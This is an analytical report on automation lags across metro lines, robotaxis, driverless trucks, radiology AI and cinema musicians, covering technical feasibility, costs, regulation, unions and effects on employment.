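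Unstaffed metro operation spread slowly. The number of cities with at least one unstaffed line rose from 13 in 2000 to 60 in 2023, and the unstaffed share of the world's metro lines rose from 9% in 2013 to 14% in 2023. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km of unstaffed line at the end of 2018 and projected that the total would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects stayed on schedule, but it roughly doubled, to 2,279 km. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports that a separate study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger found only 1,686 km in 2023, probably because that study used a narrower definition.

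The age of the world's metros only partly explains why most still have staff on their trains. From 2013 to 2023, metro networks grew by about 9,500 km, while their unstaffed length grew by about 1,600 km. Even if all the unstaffed track was new, more than four fifths of the added track opened with staff on the trains. Much of it was in China, where lower wages may have made drivers cheaper to keep, though UITP doesn't give reasons. Unstaffed track made up nearly a third of the growth after 2020, so automation is becoming more common on new lines.

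### Converting an old line in Paris

The Paris operator, RATP, was the first to convert a busy existing line without closing it for long. Its board received a paper on the idea in 2002 and approved the conversion of line 1 in April 2004, according to Rail Engineer. The first automatic trains carried passengers in November 2011. According to RATP's *Metro line 1*, the last trains with drivers left the line in February 2013, almost nine years after the board approved the conversion.

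Automating Line 1 of the Paris Metro took so long partly because the city's highways authority did not allow the work to interrupt traffic. Crews worked at night, and train service sometimes ended at 10:30 p.m. RATP said it never interrupted service, but Clearsy's *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020) describes partial closures, such as on Sunday mornings, that continued for up to several months, with buses replacing trains. RATP also had to replace the signals and trains, open a new control center, and run trains with and without drivers on the same track for more than a year.

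RATP installed 954 platform doors, according to ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today*. The doors were useful even apart from automation. People on the track and passengers blocking train doors had caused 72% of the delays on line 1, according to Intelligent Transport's *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation*. Part of what RATP spent on automation therefore paid for a more punctual line.

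A blog post, Public Transport Experience's *Boris Blunder or Brilliant Bonus [3]* (2012), put the projected cost at about €100 million for the conversion and €480 million for new trains. Whether such a project pays depends heavily on when the operator does it. If automation saved the pay of 250 drivers at €60,000 each, the operator would save €15 million a year, which is worth about €147 million over twenty years at a discount rate of 8%. If the old trains need replacing anyway, the savings would cover the €100 million conversion. If they have decades of life left, the savings would cover only a quarter of the €580 million total, although the operator could recover some of the difference by using the old trains on another line.

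UITP likewise concludes from real projects that an operator can recover its investment within ten years when a conversion coincides with the end of the old equipment's life, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. A presentation published by Alamys (2012), an association of Latin American metros, also lists aging signals and trains as the opportunity to automate Paris line 4. The first driverless trains ran on that line in September 2022, and RATP finished converting it in December 2023.

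RATP kept line 1's drivers, moving them to other lines or training them for supervisory work. This made automation easier to negotiate but delayed the savings, since the wage bill fell only as drivers retired and RATP hired fewer new ones.

### London and New York

A month after the first automatic trains ran on line 1, the trade journal Local Transport Today expected London to follow (*London set to bite bullet on driverless tubes*, 2011). Tube trains still have drivers, although several lines run at GoA2. Many of the deep tunnels are too narrow for a walkway that passengers could use to escape without a driver's help. A Transport for London paper leaked in 2020 estimated that converting the whole network would cost about £7 billion and judged it poor value. The drivers' unions also oppose the change and can shut down much of the network with a strike.

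Each new fleet of trains with driver's cabs makes it harder to reconsider whether to run trains without drivers. In 2018 Transport for London ordered trains with cabs for the Piccadilly line, to replace trains from the 1970s. If the new trains last as long, the line will still have cabs after 2050.

New York's subway usually has two people on each train, an operator who drives and a conductor who works the doors. Most metros run without conductors, so eliminating the job requires no new technology. The transit workers' union has protected the job through its contracts and in the state legislature, which passed a bill in 2025 to require two-person crews. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill that December, but her veto did not change the union's contract.

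Removing the operator as well would be much harder. A 2022 study for the Metropolitan Transportation Authority found that only 128 of the subway's 472 stations could be fitted with platform doors, at a cost of about $7 billion. Many of the other stations have platforms that are too narrow, too weak or too obstructed by columns.

### From the Urban Challenge to paid rides

In November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles competed in the final of the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They had to cover about 60 miles of streets on a closed air base in California, obeying traffic laws among cars with human drivers. Six finished, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University won.

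Google started its self-driving car project two years after the Urban Challenge and hired several veterans of the contest. In 2015 one of its cars drove Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin with no one else in the car. The project became the company Waymo, which began a paid taxi service in Phoenix in 2018, with an employee at the wheel on most trips. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, thirteen years after the Urban Challenge.

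### Why a demonstration was not enough

A 60-mile drive can show that a car handles ordinary traffic, but it says almost nothing about crashes, because people crash so rarely. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

e^(−λn)

The maker of a driverless car would have to test it for about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. This assumes a death rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles for human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need more than eleven years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to nearly 400 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument in 2016, using a slightly lower death rate.

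Companies can learn about less serious crashes much sooner because they are more common. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer in those places, but it comes from the company and covers too few miles to establish whether they also reduce deaths.

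Individual crashes matter too, not only the average crash rate. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have known not to move. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later.

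Waymo also restricts its cars to areas it has mapped in detail and tested. These range from 130 square kilometers in Houston to more than 900 around Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). A taxi driver who moves to another city needs no such preparation. Driverless service becomes feasible for Waymo one area at a time, much as automatic switching reached telephone users one exchange at a time.

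Progress on freeways has been uneven. Unlike city streets, they have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but vehicles need a longer distance to stop at high speed, and Paxton (2026) points out in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that a mistake is more likely to kill someone. In 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months and began gradually returning them at the end of July.

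### How much help the cars need

Waymo's driverless cars still get help from people. When a car can't determine what to do, it can stop and request guidance from a remote worker. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles.

Waymo's cars stop for remote help too often to be called fully independent, but the help takes little labor. If each stop took a remote worker five minutes, the total would be about 13,500 hours, or 26 people working full time for the quarter. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in those three months, which would have taken human drivers more than 2.2 million hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. In practice Waymo needs more than 26 remote workers, because some have to wait for calls, and it also needs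 people to clean, charge and repair the cars. Even so, remote help would have to be many times more frequent to cancel out the saving on drivers.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October 2026, up from six metropolitan areas in February, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates for the ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles.

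In California, the state with the best public data, Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous peak in April. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo may have been adding cars faster than customers, or moving cars to prepare for new areas.

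Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The state counts any contact, however minor, so the figure can't be compared with police statistics on human drivers.

It is clearer that robotaxis work than that they have passed the break-even point. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, and lost $620 million more than a year before. These losses don't show that a mature robotaxi service would lose money, because the division includes other businesses and a company opening in new cities spends heavily before it earns anything there. But investors are still paying for a large part of the service.

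### Driverless trucks

Long-distance trucking once looked like the easiest driving job to automate, since a truck spends most of its time on the same highways. Paxton lists trucking ventures that failed, were sold or were abandoned, including Starsky Robotics, Embark, TuSimple's American business, and Uber's and Waymo's truck projects. A loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car and does more damage in a crash.

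Drivers also do things besides driving. If a truck breaks down on a highway, the law requires someone to set out flares or warning triangles. A driverless truck has no one on board to do this, and Paxton describes the rule as a major issue for Aurora, the leading company. Aurora's solution is to mount warning lights on the truck, but it needed regulators to accept them as a substitute, because otherwise even a truck that drove perfectly would have needed a person on board.

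Aurora had driven about 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, less than 0.2% of the 250 million miles in the earlier calculation and too few to show much yet about deaths. Its earlier trucks had carried an observer as a safeguard, but in July it introduced trucks with no one behind the wheel. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes this change and a network of ten routes across the southern United States. Two truck makers, PACCAR and Volvo, had still not approved running without an observer, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026). Aurora's competitor Kodiak has chosen Dallas to Houston for its first long-distance driverless route, according to WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026).

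Aurora's prices indicate roughly where the break-even point lies. It plans to charge trucking companies at least $0.85 a mile for the driving system, or more than $2 a mile to carry freight itself, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). American trucking companies pay human drivers roughly $1 a mile in wages and benefits. A company using the driving system would therefore save a modest amount, at most about 15 cents a mile, and would also have to buy a more expensive truck.

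Longer driving hours are probably worth more. Federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour break, but an automated truck can keep going. Aurora hopes to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, bringing in $80 million a year. That is $400,000 a truck, or 200,000 miles a year at $2 a mile, about twice what one driver usually covers.

These are still plans. Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million. Its largest agreement, for 500 trucks at Hirschbach Motor Lines in 2027 and 2028, is a memorandum of understanding.

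### Rules and unions

American states largely decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on their roads, while the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and rules for interstate trucking. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, which is one reason so many truck routes start there. California banned even the testing of self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the state gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits in August, and that these require a safety driver.

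The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, sued to overturn the new rules days before the state issued the permits. The union argues that California did not study the economic effects properly or weigh the risk to other road users. Even if the union wins, the state could do the study and reissue the rules, so the lawsuit alone is unlikely to cause a long delay. The union has also sought laws requiring a person in every heavy truck. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

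California's ban probably had little effect on when driverless trucks became feasible, because companies could develop them in Texas. The ban would matter more from now on, because a truck that needs a driver for the California part of its route saves much less than one that can make the whole trip without a driver.

### Comparing rail and road

By 2023, the automation lag for metros had reached about 42 years, counting from Kobe, and most lines still had drivers. On old lines, the delay comes largely from having to rebuild stations and replace trains before the operator can save any wages. Agreements with staff then delay the savings further. New lines avoid most of these obstacles, but their record on automation is mixed. This suggests that a driver's wage, spread across a thousand passengers at a time, is often too small a part of a metro's cost to decide whether a city builds it driverless.

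A taxi driver's pay, by contrast, is a large part of the cost of every ride, and a robotaxi runs on existing streets. Owners also replace cars much sooner than trains. Now that robotaxis work, they could therefore spread much faster than unstaffed metros. They have taken nineteen years since the Urban Challenge to reach 15 American cities, but developers spent most of that time making them reliable. The lag is six years so far if measured from the first public rides without a driver in 2020.

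Driverless trucks have been feasible for too short a time to show a long delay in adoption. For nearly all of the decade since the first convincing highway demonstrations in the mid-2010s, nobody could buy a truck that was safe to run without anyone in it, so those years should not count as a delay in adoption.

### Drivers' jobs and pay

So far the effect on employment is small. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's California rides in September equaled the work of about 4,500 drivers. Some of those rides would not have happened without Waymo, so it probably displaced fewer drivers than that.

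Job counts may also miss the effect of robotaxis on drivers. Ride-hailing drivers are mostly contractors who choose their own hours, so Uber does not need to dismiss them when demand falls. They wait longer between fares and earn less per hour, and some eventually quit. There are still no reliable estimates of how much robotaxis have reduced drivers' earnings. Even in San Francisco, the effect would be hard to isolate from changes in fares, commissions and the number of drivers.

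Automation is further from replacing truck drivers. Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to be building driverless trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). If each truck did the work of two drivers, a year's production would replace 2,000 of about 2.2 million drivers, or 0.1%. Far more drivers than that retire or change jobs every year. Even at ten times that production rate, driverless trucks would take over only about 1% of the work each year.

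## Radiologists and image-reading AI

American hospitals now struggle to fill jobs for radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, even though software first beat radiologists on a test almost ten years ago. Radiologists look easier to replace than drivers because American hospitals keep nearly all their scans in digital form and can run image-reading software without the new infrastructure or vehicles that driverless transport needs.

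### Hinton's prediction

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates this prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on AI's capabilities, but the advice also depended on how hospitals use radiologists.

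Hinton has revised the prediction several times. In 2023 he gave AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to The New Republic. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

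By June 2026 Hinton was calling himself "way early" in Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said cheaper reading had led to more scans rather than fewer radiologists. He had also misunderstood the job, because the radiologist he knew best was a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

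In that interview, Hinton recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. But in 2016 he said that AI would read scans better than radiologists, which is a claim about technical feasibility, not adoption.

### The job market in 2026

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had ten years ago. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the economics of radiology, counted about 37,500 who treated Medicare patients in 2023. A recruiting site found 7,469 open jobs in May 2026, or roughly one for every five of those radiologists. Of these jobs, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

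Radiology residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to a CNN report republished by GRASP Lab as *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

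Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand than the number of radiologists, because hospitals can only hire people who have trained, and a residency lasts five or six years. A survey figure for pay that Mousa cites, $520,000, was 48% above the 2015 level, but only around 10% above it after inflation, because consumer prices had risen by about a third.

Because training takes years, following Hinton's advice could have worsened the radiologist shortage. If residency programs had stopped admitting people in 2017, almost no new radiologists would have qualified since about 2022.

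### From test sets to hospitals

In 2017, Stanford researchers released CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it on more than 100,000 X-rays, and it beat a panel of radiologists on a test set. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology.

Most of these products look for one condition on one kind of scan. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans. A radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong, and many narrow programs together are a poor substitute. If a hospital ran 30 programs on each scan and each one wrongly flagged 2% of healthy patients, 45% of healthy patients (1 − 0.98³⁰) would get at least one false alarm, assuming the programs' errors are independent.

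Models' performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which use different equipment and keep different records. If a model goes from catching 95% of cases to 75%, it misses five times as many patients. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

Developers make the problem worse by training on unambiguous images, because experts can label those with confidence. In a 2022 study, a pneumonia model did poorly when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. So CheXNet's result, like the DARPA Urban Challenge, showed only that software could do part of the job under favorable conditions.

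### The earlier failure in mammography

Radiology had already been through one round of automation. In 1998 the FDA approved *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for a radiologist to inspect. Early trials had found that radiologists were more accurate with it. In 2001 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began paying radiologists about $7 extra per screening mammogram for using it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

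The software did not help. In a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. A review of other studies found that having a second person check each mammogram caught more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back for further tests. Adding a computer raised callbacks by 10% and caught no more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software's use in 2018.

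Computer-aided detection reached three quarters of its market in twelve years without becoming technically feasible in this report's sense. Payment rules can speed up adoption as well as delay it, and wide use of a medical technology is weak evidence that it works.

This history is weak evidence that today's models will fail too. *Deep learning in breast imaging* explains that engineers had to tell the old software which features to look for, such as the shape of a lump, while newer models learn the useful features from the images. The history is better evidence of how far trials can mislead. One study of 27 radiologists found essentially no correlation between their performance on a standard test set and their performance on real patients.

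### Working with a machine that makes mistakes

Nearly all radiology AI assists radiologists, who check each result. About 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One. Mousa cites an estimate of 48% for 2024, but that counts any use at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

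Checking the software's alarms takes radiologists time. Suppose 1% of scans show an abnormality, and the software catches 95% of these but flags 5% of the normal scans. In 10,000 scans it will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five of every six alarms are false. The radiologist has to check every alarm and still read every scan. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down for this reason. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who describes himself as an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One that it adds to his work.

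Radiologists can also trust the software too much. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same images without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, probably because doctors took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the image was clean. Knowable Magazine also describes the opposite error, in which radiologists wrongly dismiss what the software finds.

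Software that writes the report is more promising, because it replaces some of the radiologist's work instead of only adding things to check. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist and a founder of Rad AI, says the company's software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, reports that the radiologist Nina Kottler also described robust efficiency gains from generative AI.

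Some companies want software to draft more of the report. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covered the designation of an Aidoc system that drafts chest X-ray reports. A rival announced the same designation for its own system in November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company faster review and more advice from the FDA, but not permission to sell the system.

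### Regulation, payment and liability

The FDA's approval standards are much stricter for autonomous software than for assistive software. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as a tool already on the market, because a physician will still read the scan. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurry one or one from an unusual scanner. The standards are stricter because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

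A few products have met the higher standard. One of them, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with such damage, it needs two sharp photographs of a set resolution, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the image quality is too low. Mousa adds that a company needs new approval whenever it retrains a model, which keeps products behind the state of the art. The FDA has since loosened this rule slightly by letting makers get some planned changes approved in advance.

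Medicare and Medicaid pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. If a reading takes ten minutes, a drafting program that makes the radiologist 20% faster saves less than two minutes, and the hospital still gets paid. A program that worked alone would save all ten minutes, but the hospital would lose the payment, making full automation unprofitable for these patients.

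**Malpractice.** Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Many insurers now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one, Berkley, sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". But a company that trusts its product enough can take on the liability itself. The maker of IDx-DR carries its own liability insurance and promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics follow the FDA's conditions.

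Before the early 2020s, few products were good enough for autonomous use, so these rules probably explain little of the delay up to then. Medicare's rule also applies only in the United States, yet radiologists in other rich countries kept reading scans too. The rules matter more as the software improves. A reader commenting on Mousa's article pointed out that software developers and other workers without such protection may fare differently, so the survival of radiologists offers them only limited reassurance.

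### How much of the job is reading scans?

Radiologists at three Canadian hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, a 2012 study found. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Herpfer argues that if AI takes over the reading, radiologists will spend more time on these other tasks.

The 36% figure is not very secure. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, reports that the study behind it observed only 14 people. He averaged its results with those from a study of a single neuroradiology trainee and put performing and interpreting scans at 66.7% of working time. That figure is higher partly because it includes hands-on procedures. Another commenter on Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans. In his old job, for example, Chang read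 150 to 200 imaging studies per night shift, or one every three to four minutes if a shift lasts ten hours.

Even if radiologists do spend only 36% of their time reading scans, their other tasks protect them less than Herpfer suggests. If software did all the reading, each scan would need 64% as much of a radiologist's time, and the number of scans would have to grow by 56% to keep the same number of radiologists busy. If reading takes two thirds of their time, the number would have to triple. AI that only reads scans can't eliminate the occupation, but it could still greatly reduce the number of radiologists unless demand grows.

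### Why scanning keeps growing

Radiologists already went through one large rise in productivity when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the change. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%.

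If the Vancouver gains applied across the United States, a 60% rise in scanning would have increased total time spent on X-rays by 26% (1.6 / 1.27 = 1.26) and cut time spent on CT scans by 19% (1.6 / 1.98 = 0.81). CT scanning grew faster than other imaging in those years, which probably offset that cut. Quicker results were one reason for the growth in scanning, much as banks opened more branches when branches became cheaper. The typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from the emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors order more scans when results arrive in time to be useful.

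Hinton thinks AI is now doing the same, but the timing doesn't fit well. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, when most AI tools were saving them little or no time. Other causes are easier to document. The number of people over 65 is growing, and they have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population. Emergency doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. AI has contributed somewhat to the growth by making scans quicker to take.

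Waiting times have also risen, whereas they fell during the digital transition. The time to get an outpatient scan read more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to a Neiman study cited by Imaging Technology News. With such a backlog, making radiologists more productive would first shorten waits rather than reduce jobs.

### The screening trials

The strongest evidence that AI can now take over some reading comes from breast cancer screening in Europe, where programs commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

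| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Interval cancers* are those diagnosed between one screening and the next, so they include cancers that the screening missed. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI did not increase them. The apparent fall of 12% could be due to chance. With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Computer-aided detection never achieved similar results in ordinary clinics. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient, and longer follow-up could help to determine this.

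A radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, and the reduction in work came from dropping most second readings. American clinics normally use only one reader. The Swedish method took about 1.15 readings per woman, so it would give American radiologists slightly more work. They can save time only if the software clears some mammograms by itself.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that tested that idea on 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations the software rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers screening had found. At the Swedish detection rate with AI, this would mean between one and two missed cancers per 10,000 women. Because the study was retrospective, it can't show whether radiologists would read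 differently if they saw only the suspicious cases.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European safety certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist must still read every other mammogram, and the certification covers only organized screening, not women with symptoms. Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal, but the software will clear only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. Constantin points out that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software, so the evidence for autonomous reporting is weaker than the publicity suggests.

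The certification is the first for breast screening, but not the first in radiology. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a European certificate for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. Screening programs will also have to decide whether to use what regulators permit.

### Are rules now the main obstacle?

In 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulations allowed it. Seth, in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, replied that AI still lacks the judgment to interpret a scan in light of a patient's history, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when software working alone makes a mistake. Both have an interest in the answer, since Katz's hospitals would save money and Seth is a radiologist at Rad AI, which sells software for radiologists.

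Katz is probably right about many screening mammograms, where the trials are good and most images are normal. He may also be right about some routine X-rays, because Langlotz cites studies in which AI could identify up to 40% of outpatient radiographs as almost certainly normal. But for CT, MRI and everything else, Langlotz assumes that AI could fully take over only about 3% of scans within five years, and he calls even that speculative. So "a great deal of radiologists" overstates the evidence so far, though systems that describe a whole scan are improving quickly.

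Seth also argues that the savings are small because radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospital operating costs. Hinton says that the radiologist is a significant part of the cost of a scan. Both statements can be true, but Hinton's comparison is the right one for a hospital deciding how to read its scans.

Better models should remove most of the technical obstacles. A model trained on data from many hospitals should lose less accuracy at a new one, and a single model that drafts the whole report would replace dozens of narrow ones. Fewer false alarms would also let radiologists work faster with AI assistance. Medicare's payment rule and the question of who pays for an error would remain, but better models would make the current arrangements harder to defend. As software improves, a radiologist who checks its work finds fewer mistakes and may look less carefully, so the required signature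 costs as much as before and protects patients less. Regulators would still have reason to worry that one fault could affect thousands of people at once.

Demand will decide whether any of this reduces employment. Langlotz estimated the effect of 15 uses of AI on each of a radiologist's tasks and projected a 33% fall in the hours needed over five years, with a range of 14 to 49%. Many of the inputs are his own judgment. He concludes that job losses are unlikely because growth in imaging will more than offset the fall, but he did not model that growth. The growth required is easy to work out:

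| Fall in hours needed per scan over five years | Growth in scanning that keeps total hours level |
|---|---|
| 14% | 3.1% a year |
| 33% | 8.3% a year |
| 49% | 14.4% a year |

The 25% rise in caseloads since 2018 averages a little over 3% a year, enough to offset only the smallest of these effects. Even CT and other cross-sectional scans, which nearly doubled in a decade, grew by only about 7% a year. If Langlotz's central estimate came true on schedule, the hours of radiologist work needed would probably fall. Langlotz considers his projections the upper end of what is likely, because hospitals will adopt AI in stages and some will resist letting it clear scans alone. Slow adoption and the present backlog are better reasons than growth in scanning to expect radiologists to keep their jobs over the next five years. Those reasons are weaker for a medical student choosing the specialty now,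 who will finish training in the early 2030s.

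## Occupations that machines displaced within a few years

American hospitals still compete for radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction. But American movie theaters lost half their musicians in about two years once they began installing sound equipment in large numbers. Digital projectors and AI writing tools also eliminated jobs quickly. These rapid losses weaken the claim that automation usually takes decades, though each involved a narrow kind of work.

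### Cinema musicians

Ordinary movie theaters employed between one and seven musicians to accompany silent films, and the grandest had orchestras of 50 to 75. Warner Bros. released *Don Juan* with a recorded score in August 1926, which makes 1926 a reasonable date for technical feasibility. Thomas Edison was already showing films with synchronized phonograph records in 1913, and counting from then would make this a slow case too, but his records drifted out of time with the picture and were too quiet for a large theater.

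The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted 140 sound projectors in the United States in August 1927, and 1,300 theaters with sound in January 1929. Two years later, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 theaters had it, or 60%. Theaters employed 19,780 members of the musicians' union in 1928–29, 13,860 the next year and 9,795 in 1930–31, according to the union's accounts of the 2% it collected from working members' income.

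The Depression began in the middle of this period and may have caused part of the loss. To separate its effect from that of sound, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) did a second study in Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had hit less than any other city of its size. The number of theater musicians there fell 63%, from 193 to 72. Three large theaters that also staged live acts kept most of their players, while the rest went from 115 musicians to 11. The loss was larger than in the country as a whole, which is what we would expect if sound was the main cause, since every theater in Washington had converted to it.

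Scottish cinemas switched to sound just as quickly. Only 14 had it in September 1929. A year later all but 27 did, and the number of unemployed musicians had risen from 70 to nearly 500, according to figures from the union's Glasgow branch that Izod cites in *Screen Tests*.

Sound film displaced theater musicians quickly because the new equipment fitted into existing theaters and the music arrived with the film as a finished product. Most of the complementary investment took place in Hollywood. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, cites an estimate by Fox's general manager that a few studios had spent more than $50 million on sound by July 1929. Once the studios stopped making silent films, a theater that kept its orchestra would have had little new to show.

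A theater that replaced three musicians, each paid $75 a week, with sound films saved $11,700 a year in wages. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 8%, those savings had a present value of about $79,000. But Fox's manager said that theaters were also doing 30% more business than in 1928, so many owners would have wanted sound even if it had saved no wages. Some small theaters in Washington could not afford sound equipment and closed.

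The union could delay the dismissals only briefly. Strikes in St. Louis in 1927 won movie musicians seven weeks at full pay, during which they didn't play, according to Local 802 AFM, the New York branch of the union. In Washington, the first theater installed sound in December 1927, but musicians across the city kept their jobs until the union signed a new agreement in October 1930. A lawsuit in San Francisco failed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reports that the union also spent more than $500,000 on a newspaper campaign against recorded music. Unlike dockworkers, who can stop a port by walking out, the musicians couldn't stop theaters from showing films that had their own soundtracks.

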